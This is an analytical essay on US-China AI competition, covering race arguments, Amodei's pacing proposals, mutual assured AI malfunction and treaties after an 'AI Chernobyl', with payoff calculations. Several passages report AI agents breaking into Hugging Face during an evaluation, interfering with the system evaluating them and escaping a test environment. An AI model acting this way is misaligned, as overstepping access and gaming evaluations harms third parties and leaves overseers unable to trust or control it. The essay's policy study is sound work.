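Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back has an expected value of 10p, and racing has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, so an agreement could make sense even if inspectors missed many violations. This result depends heavily on the value of 2 for racing alone. A government that valued a lone victory at 12 would race even if it were certain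 that its rival would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman think governments could verify a ban on superintelligence, though not one on AI in general. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, would be distinguishable from civilian AI, and would not yet be part of the economy. This is probably too optimistic. Companies train frontier models to sell them, so the training run that produced a superintelligence might look just like the run for next year's product. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by limiting all large training runs, but that would require governments to give up much more than Katzke and Futerman's narrow ban would.

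### Talking a race into existence

Talk of an AI race may also help create one. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk is risky whether or not anyone is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up their warning and adds that it makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. The mechanism resembles the security dilemma. Officials who hear that a rival is racing spend money and remove rules to avoid losing. The rival sees this and concludes that they are racing.

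Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger forms of the story almost only in the West. He says the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

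Those companies have found the story useful. According to a Transformer article based on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Politicians of both parties talk the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell on the need to beat China, and argues that this language has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home.

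The companies could still be right, since a warning can be true even when whoever gives it profits from it. Transformer discloses connections of its own. Its main funder also gave OpenAI $30 million and supported research centres that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls.

The effects of race talk matter more than the motives behind it, but there is little evidence of those effects. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, and although Gao's comments are similar, he speaks for a think tank and not for the government. The argument against race talk also weakens with time, because if such talk does persuade China to race, an American official who believes there is a race is no longer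 mistaken.

### How supporters of racing can answer

The danger of war may be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suppose. Rendall and colleagues oppose a race, but they give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack to prevent one. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that a government might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively. The first reason doesn't help supporters of the strong version much, because if Chinese leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they aren't racing to build it.

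Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational despite the risk of losing control. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome equally disastrous. The United States will then race, even though it knows it is endangering humanity. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring its estimate of the chance that China will build one below 10%. A supporter of racing can reasonably expect any treaty to meet this test.

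Trump goes further and says that winning would itself help deal with the risks, Superville and Tang report. Bessent gave a reason when he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". A leader does have more influence over standards. But a standard doesn't help anyone control a superintelligence if nobody knows how, and moving faster leaves the leader less time to find out.

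To address concentrated power at home, Aschenbrenner proposes a government project with a sound chain of command, a coalition of democracies, and later a regime to stop the technology from spreading. That would be safer than leaving a superintelligence to one company, but it still depends on the goodwill of whoever is at the top, which is what Katzke and Futerman fear. A supporter of racing can reply that a Chinese superintelligence would concentrate power at least as much, in a country that already has fewer checks.

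Supporters of the weak version can avoid the trap. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and the three dangers they describe come from superintelligence. But supporters who rely on this distinction can no longer say that there is no day after tomorrow if China wins. To oppose a ban on superintelligence, they would have to show that it would also take away the country's ordinary commercial and military advantages. They could easily show this for MIRI's draft, since its limits would prohibit training runs that companies already carry out, but it would be much harder to show for a ban that left room for better products.

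Defenders of race talk can point out that China announced its ambitions first. In 2017 its government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer itself dates American fears of losing the race to that year. They can add that a cautious government has to plan for what a rival could do, since a rival can change its intentions faster than anyone can build a data centre. This is a good reason to keep watching China and to keep some lead, but a weaker reason to refuse to find out whether China would stop, because a government would lose very little by asking.

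On 10 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue with Beijing on "super intelligence", in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. He warned both countries to "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Washington's version of careful racing with China therefore now means talking about tests and accidents while both countries develop AI as fast as they like. The dialogue may prevent a misunderstanding, but it gives neither country more time to learn how to control the AI it is building.

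## The case for slowing down from a lead

Supporters of pacing want to slow American companies down while the United States is ahead. They would use export controls to keep China behind in the meantime and seek a wider agreement with Beijing later. Like Bessent, they fear a Chinese victory. But they also fear that American companies will lose control of their own models, and they think a lead is worth little unless someone uses it to prevent that.

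### From an open letter to a draft law

Pacing takes its name from an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun dates the letter to the end of July 2026. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, reports more than 1,300 signatories. Much of the debate is about how much AI research AI can already do. Noahpinion describes a test on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, over similar periods of five to seven days. We can't tell from such results when AI could do all AI research.

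Amodei used the letter's title for his September essay. Besides self-improvement, he was alarmed by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so safety researchers could use the extra time to study these behaviors.

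His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops so they could check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow. Next, companies in democratic countries would make the agreement among themselves, for which they would need a waiver from antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The steps can overlap, and Anthropic committed to the first immediately.

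Agreements with China could start with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, which would be the least demanding. Later ones might require tests before release, create a global standards body, or limit the speed of AI self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on AI progress would be much harder to agree on, because a government could gain enormously by breaking it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so narrow that breaking it would not give a government an existential military advantage.

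According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would meanwhile hold China back through controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres, theft of models and unauthorised distillation. He hopes these measures will widen the American lead over three to five years and make room for negotiation. Until then, he says, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects could overtake them and enable China to dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

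Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the law Amodei outlined in November, which is based on five principles.

1. Risk assessment. Companies would assess a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, not only before its release, and would report serious incidents.

2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

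3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as some banks have to admit supervisors.

4. A speed limit on self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It could still use the model for safety work, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

5. Pacing. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computation, but he doesn't say what the levels should be.

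The speed limit is the most concrete of these. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He would let companies keep using AI for routine work such as filtering data, as they have long done. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running away.

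Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day version of the wait. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

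Amodei still rejects a pause, and not only because of China. He also cites the benefits of AI, and he promises to stop if he no longer believes that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer would matter in a negotiation, because if the benefits alone are reason enough to continue, China's agreement to stop would not change his position. Anthropic has been more open to the idea. According to Scientific American, it once suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

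### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both countries advance equally fast. The leader then drops to a fraction r of full speed. Each month the follower gains 1 − r months of progress on it, so the lead lasts L/(1 − r) months. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in rL/(1 − r) months at full speed. The difference is the delay it has gained:

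L/(1 − r) − rL/(1 − r) = L

The delay is therefore L months, whatever r is. For example, a leader that is six months ahead and drops to half speed keeps its lead for 12 months and delays its progress by six. The lead would last five years at 90% of full speed and six months if the leader stopped completely, but the delay would still be six months in both cases. Slowing down more gently only spreads the same delay over a longer period.

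Amodei wants "an extra year or two". According to Freedom Bunker's account of his November essay, he also thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the lead at "several months or more", and Epoch AI puts the average at seven months. If China carried on at full speed, even a 12-month lead would allow only one extra year, and the United States would have no lead left at the end of it. With a lead of six to 12 months, a government that insisted on staying three months ahead could delay by only three to nine months.

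Slowing the follower helps much more. If it moves at a fraction c of full speed, and c is greater than r, the delay grows to L(1 − r)/(c − r). With a six-month lead, a leader at half speed and a follower at three-quarters speed, the lead lasts two years and the delay is one year. If the follower also drops to half speed, the gap never closes, and the leader can continue at half speed indefinitely. This is a strong argument for export controls, but they would have to work better than they have so far. A follower at three-quarters speed falls nine months further behind a full-speed leader every three years, yet China has stayed within 14 months of the United States since 2023 with far fewer chips.

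A follower that learns from the leader's models will slow down when the leader does. Suppose a fraction d of its progress comes from the leader and slows in proportion to the leader's progress. The follower's speed becomes (1 − d) + dr, and the delay is L/(1 − d), again regardless of r. If China owed half its progress to American models, a six-month lead would allow a year of delay and a 12-month lead would allow two years, which would make Amodei's figures achievable.

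Nobody knows the value of d, but we can make a rough guess. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On its own, the Chinese laboratory would then move at about 53% of the American speed. If it is in fact keeping pace, and learning from American models explains all of the difference, d is about 0.47, and a seven-month lead would give about 13 months. But Chinese developers may also keep pace because they use their chips more efficiently, as analysts told Fortune, and then a slowdown would gain less.

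Copying can also reduce the lead L to nearly zero, because a spy who steals a finished model's weights gives the follower the leader's capabilities overnight. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for this reason and wants companies to use a slowdown to improve their security. Preventing distillation would also help, since a follower slows down more when it loses access to American models than when it copies from a slower leader.

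Parrack also doubts that the American advantage should be measured in months. The United States has about nine times China's compute, so it could run roughly nine times as many AI workers even if the two countries' models were equally good, and it could use the extra compute to speed up its research again. If that is right, the United States can slow down by more than its present lead without falling behind. But few governments would willingly let a rival catch up to test this, and the argument fails if export controls stop preserving the compute gap.

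These calculations treat the United States as a single developer. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so if Anthropic delays, it may lose customers without slowing the country down, which is a good reason to want a law. The calculations also assume steady progress, which is a poor assumption if AI begins to build its successors. A follower whose AI began doing this while the leader waited could overtake the leader much sooner than calculated.

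### Slowing China while asking for its help

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Chinese state media already call the controls containment. A call for restraint is unlikely to change their minds, because the slowdown would be temporary, while the controls would be meant to last for years. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China are upending progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

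A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in the New Indian Express, models the problem as a race between two players. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. This outcome ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. In the New Indian Express, the policy specialist Aditya Sinha therefore criticizes Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. Shared data might at least persuade Chinese officials that the danger is real.

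A larger lead may also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) warns that it could look to China "like a closing window", and cites a 2025 report that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Katzke and Futerman feared such a war, and a government that slowed down from a large lead would leave more time for one to start.

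Amodei answered this in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, both would have good economic and military reasons to keep going, and nothing would hold them back. A country with a lead can at least slow down without immediately losing first place. Export controls also don't rule out agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the 1970s while Western governments restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But the two were roughly equal in nuclear strength, whereas Amodei would ask China to accept limits while it is behind.

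The timing is harder to defend. Amodei expects export controls to widen the lead over three to five years, but in September he thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right about both, most of the benefit of the controls will come after the danger, while the resentment they cause in Beijing will hinder an agreement now. He could argue for keeping the present controls because lifting them would speed China up, but tighter controls would need a further justification.

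### Rules that suit the leader

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company was leading the market and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the September essay, and it had already adopted the tests he wanted the government to require of others. Such rules may keep the leading companies ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, says that frontier companies with armies of lawyers would write the rules and then "close the club behind them".

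Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Banks admit supervisors because governments make them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have no such power, and if they earn a fifth of what its employees earn, many will apply to join it. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in, but thezvi writes that the evaluators don't have all the promised access, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

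The November essay answers some of this. Amodei now says no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he wants the law to require evaluators. The law he proposes would exempt smaller companies, let US states set stricter rules, and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. Anthropic has also accepted a delay that its competitors have not. But he doesn't explain who would choose the evaluators or pay them, and Le Pogam complains that he says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut a model down.

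The objection also matters abroad, because if the rules protect American companies, foreign governments have good reason to see them as a way to keep everyone else out. Sinha notes that every measure Amodei would use to slow China would also slow any other country trying to catch up, including India. The wider agreement Amodei hopes for would eventually need some of those countries to join.

### The step that pacing allows

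People who want to ban superintelligence object that pacing only delays the most dangerous step, because a company may still use its new model to help build a more capable one once the waiting period ends. Häggström had earlier compared the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 was closer than 50 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, Anthropic's 14-day wait will delay it by only 84 days.

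The proposed law does better under the same calculation. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to what Amodei wants. That total probably overstates the delay, because companies would keep making progress with their older models during each wait. Regulators could also extend a wait or block a training run, so they could in principle stop a company before the dangerous step. However, they would need to recognise the danger first, and Nathan Lambert, who also appears on *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. He still prefers pacing to a pause.

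Competition with China would make it harder for officials to refuse approval. Unless China also slowed down, delays totaling 12 to 18 months could use up the whole American lead. The pressure to approve the next model would then be greatest when the lead was nearly gone, which is also when the models would be most capable. An official who thought a model too dangerous to build on would have to justify letting China go first.

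Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop without waiting for its competitors, because a company that is on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. Others call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". A company that stopped while its American competitors were only a few months behind would, by itself, delay frontier AI development very little. It could gain more time only if other companies or governments followed its example, and those governments would still have to decide what to do about China.

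## The case for deterrence, or for a deal after a disaster

Pacing and a worldwide halt both require rival governments to eventually agree to restrain themselves. Some analysts think Washington and Beijing won't agree to this by treaty under current conditions. One group expects each government to hold the other back by threatening to sabotage its most dangerous projects. Another expects a deal, but only after an AI disaster frightens both leaders into making one.

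### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, named the sabotage threat mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that no government can safely let a rival build the only superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A threatened government would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Each government can foresee this, so none should try to build one.

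A government might start by secretly spoiling a rival's training runs, then openly attack the project over computer networks, then bomb data centres, and finally hit targets unrelated to AI. Each step up this escalation ladder gives the rival a chance to back down. MAIM is both a forecast that governments will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway and a recommendation that they agree on rules to make the temptation less dangerous.

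MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to strike first because the other could still destroy it in retaliation. MAIM, however, depends on striking first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges the difference and compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Hidden submarines helped to keep the peace in the Cold War because they guaranteed retaliation, but MAIM needs data centres to stay exposed, because a government with a hidden one could race without fear of sabotage.

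For the threat of sabotage to work, governments must be able to see one another's projects and know roughly what would provoke an attack. The sabotage has to succeed, the rival has to believe the threat, and both sides have to be able to stop before they are at war.

### Seeing a project in time

Frontier data centres are easy to see because they are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have remarkably lax security. But a foreign government also needs to know what the models inside can do. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay giving its author's views rather than the whole institute's, points out that developers themselves can't predict what their models will be able to do, and that a model can become much more capable after its main training. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has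 an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that the case for MAIM underrates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to step in. In its essay, MIRI doubts that anyone can count on this. A recursion might go too fast for others to notice and respond. The approach to it is also gradual, as AI takes over a little more of the research with each model, so a government could advance in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war.

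Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line needn't be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, while a company that automates the last tenth of its research gives no such signal.

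Under MAIM, governments would also try to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would let them draw finer lines later. MIRI's essay calls this circular because a government can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it can't see whether the rival has crossed it. It therefore can't use the threat to get its inspectors in.

Spies could break the circle by supplying a rough first picture. But relying on them puts MAIM in conflict with other plans to slow AI down. Amodei and Parrack want American laboratories to be much harder to spy on, so that China can't steal their models. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should want laboratories to stay below the highest level of security. But a spy with enough access to judge a project's progress may well have enough to steal the result.

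The MIRI essay would draw the line much earlier, at the advanced chip factories and large clusters of chips that frontier AI needs. Governments can watch those, and would have more time to respond. But an early line would turn MAIM into a way of enforcing something close to MIRI's own treaty, and both governments would have to give up AI products they want.

### How good the sabotage would have to be

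Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, is a famous success, but according to MIRI's essay it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers who notice tampering can go back to the last sound version of their model. Missiles might not do much better. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the American research institute RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the whole scheme, partly arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an attacker has easier targets, such as the supply of the best AI chips, which powerful states could block for months or years.

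Rehman and colleagues also doubt that a credible threat would deter anyone. A government that halts gives up its project, which is about all it would lose if it raced and was attacked, so it may as well race.

Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 10 to a government, a sabotaged bid is worth −1, and stopping is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth 10(1 − s) − s, or 10 − 11s, so the threat of sabotage deters the government only if s is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the attacker also did damage worth 9 to the rest of the country, a sabotaged bid would be worth −10. Racing would then be worth 10(1 − s) − 10s, and any s above 50% would be enough to deter the government.

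Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, a threat to make the project fail, from punishment, a threat of further harm. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which usually provokes less escalation. But unless sabotage is almost certain to work, MAIM also needs punishment, which means threatening a wider war. The figures look better for MAIM if leaders are risk-averse, as MIRI's essay acknowledges they may be, and worse if leaders think losing the race would end their country.

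Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a government that raced regardless. Protecting data centres would use up money it could have spent on research, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. The war games described in the MIRI essay offer some support for this. In them, the United States and China often sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly. The essay counts this as a failure because even physical attacks never stopped AI development, though the sample is small. Someone who wants time for safety work might disagree. If sabotage delayed both countries by six months, the United States would gain nearly as much time as it could by using up its average lead, and it would keep the lead. However, frightened researchers working in secret might not use the time very well.

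### Attacking a nuclear power

Hendrycks and Khoja use Iran as their example of pre-emption, but unlike the United States and China, Iran has no nuclear weapons. Governments have hesitated to attack even when the target couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, and decided against it.

Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would make war more likely, because each government would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity and might attack after misreading something. They call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. They are right that rivals in a race are tempted to attack, as Katzke and Futerman also argued. But a policy of pre-emption gives armed forces a reason to prepare attacks in advance,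 and a government that discovers them during a crisis may strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat deters even if the victim can't tell who attacked. That may be true, but a government can't negotiate with an attacker it can't identify. It might also blame a rival for something an AI did without orders. Even if two governments agreed on what would provoke them, they might not be safe, because others can attack too. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia can't otherwise compete.

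Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres and essential services so that no attack could cripple it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single advance would let one country dominate. If so, no government will have a good enough reason to bomb a data centre. But if superintelligence arrives suddenly, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, resilience may not save the country that comes second.

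To estimate whether MAIM would work, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Their product is about 25%, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But he defines the sabotage as causing a delay of that length, so the chance of the delay should be 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. These are one analyst's guesses, but Delaney is sympathetic to the argument for MAIM and still thinks it more likely than not that it won't work.

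### Waiting for an "AI Chernobyl"

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI, also think a treaty is unlikely, but they expect the US and Chinese leaders to make a deal in an emergency. In 2024 they published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. Their October 2026 study, "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty", is based on interviews with negotiators whom Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, describes as the top people in the field.

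On the podcast, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a rogue AI to eventually cause deaths, which the brothers call an "AI Chernobyl". His example was a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He thinks Trump would then meet Xi directly. The United States would have to verify that China had stopped, and he says it doesn't yet have the technology to do so with confidence. The brothers therefore advise the United States to prepare its enforcement tools now.

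Harris hasn't always sounded so sure about treaties. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports that he said in July it was starting to feel as though a treaty with China would "have to be on the table". The remark was notable because he is known as a China hawk. The two statements are compatible, since a treaty can be necessary and still not happen.

Arms-control negotiators are good judges of why treaties fail, but their experience is less useful for predicting how two leaders would react to an unprecedented kind of disaster. After a blackout on that scale, each government might suspect the other of causing it and decide that it needed better AI to defend itself. The advice to prepare is sounder than the forecast, because leaders can agree to a deal in a week, but nobody can register a country's chips or train inspectors that quickly. Delaney likewise recommends research on verification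 to both supporters and critics of MAIM.

### What earlier shocks produced

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the obvious precedent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, nuclear negotiations between the Americans and Soviets had produced "zero substantive results" before the crisis. By the following summer, the two governments had agreed on a hotline between their capitals and a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

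The crisis was one of several causes of the treaty. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* also credits the fear that very large nuclear tests had caused in the 1950s, and diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. The treaty was modest. Both countries could keep testing underground, and neither had to give up any warheads. They didn't need inspectors, because each could detect the forbidden tests from a distance. They didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

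Chernobyl had a similar result. Within five months of the 1986 accident, governments adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond, but neither convention limited nuclear power. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments would quickly agree to measures that required little of them and were easy to check, and a limit on what AI can do might take another ten years.

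China may also be harder to persuade than the Soviet Union was. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the Cuban missile crisis gave American and Russian leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe, and that China never had a similar experience. It adds that Chinese leaders would see limits on their AI as arms control, which they associate with the Soviet Union's decline. A shared disaster might frighten them, but it wouldn't remove their suspicion of arms control.

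OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but this was a much smaller shock and led to no limit on development. In September Washington announced an AI dialogue with Beijing and a channel for reporting incidents. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, writes that this channel may be no more than Bessent and China's vice premier calling each other. In the week of his summit with Xi, Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and compared fears about its safety to other supposed hoaxes, such as climate change. After meeting Xi, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

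It is unclear whether the incident led to the dialogue. The Center for American Progress said that rogue AI incidents had made talks urgent, but Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos, a new Anthropic model, may have put AI safety on the two governments' agenda for the first time since their only official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Companies reacted more strongly than governments. Amodei cited the July incident when he called for pacing, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after another model escaped from its test environment.

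The Harris brothers can fairly reply that nobody died at Hugging Face. But if only deaths will make leaders act, nobody can test the forecast until people have died, and nobody knows how many deaths it would take. Governments may also get used to AI incidents if each is only slightly worse than the last.

### Agreeing when to brake

A deal made after a disaster comes too late to prevent that disaster. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that governments agree beforehand on warning signs that would oblige them to slow or pause particular kinds of development. Possible signs include a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities,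 and unusual growth in the use of computing power. Washington and Beijing would only have to agree on which catastrophes neither of them wants, not on values or a general limit on the pace of development.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating so easy to detect and so damaging to the cheater that states are better off complying. Governments may also agree more readily to slow down if warning signs appear than to slow down immediately. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary can sign because it expects never to have to slow down, while a worried government signs because it expects a slowdown to be needed. But when a warning sign appears, the sceptical government has a strong reason to dispute it. Most of Wagman's signs are matters of degree, so they are as open to dispute as MAIM's red line.

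One of these signs may have appeared already. Wagman herself says that OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Negotiators would have to decide whether an incident like that was serious enough to require a slowdown, and which countries would have to slow down. If only the country where a sign appeared had to, it would usually be the United States, because its models tend to reach new capabilities first. If both had to, Beijing would have to hold back its own companies because of an incident in an American laboratory.

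## Which game the states are playing

Supporters of the four positions assume different payoffs. Advocates of a halt think that a state racing alone would probably lose control of the AI it built, and so would gain nothing. Bessent talks as if losing to China would be about as bad as a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to be tempted to race and want to make racing fail. A small example with two states shows how much these assumptions matter.

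### Three games from one example

Suppose two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. As in the earlier example of a government deciding whether to stop, winning is worth 10, a catastrophe costs each state 100, and mutual restraint is worth 0. Losing the race costs 10. The chance of catastrophe is p1 if one state races and p2 if both do. A state that races alone and avoids a catastrophe wins. If both race and avoid one, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss cancel out. On average, a state then gets:

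- 10(1 − p1) − 100p1, or 10 − 110p1, if it races alone
- −10(1 − p1) − 100p1, or −10 − 90p1, if it holds back while its rival races
- −100p2 if both race

When its rival holds back, a state gains by racing only if 10(1 − p1) is greater than 100p1, which means p1 must be below 10/110, or about 9%. In general, the threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. When its rival races, a state is better off racing too only if p2 is below 10% + 0.9p1. Small changes in the two risks therefore produce three different games.

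| Risk if one races (p1) | Risk if both race (p2) | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
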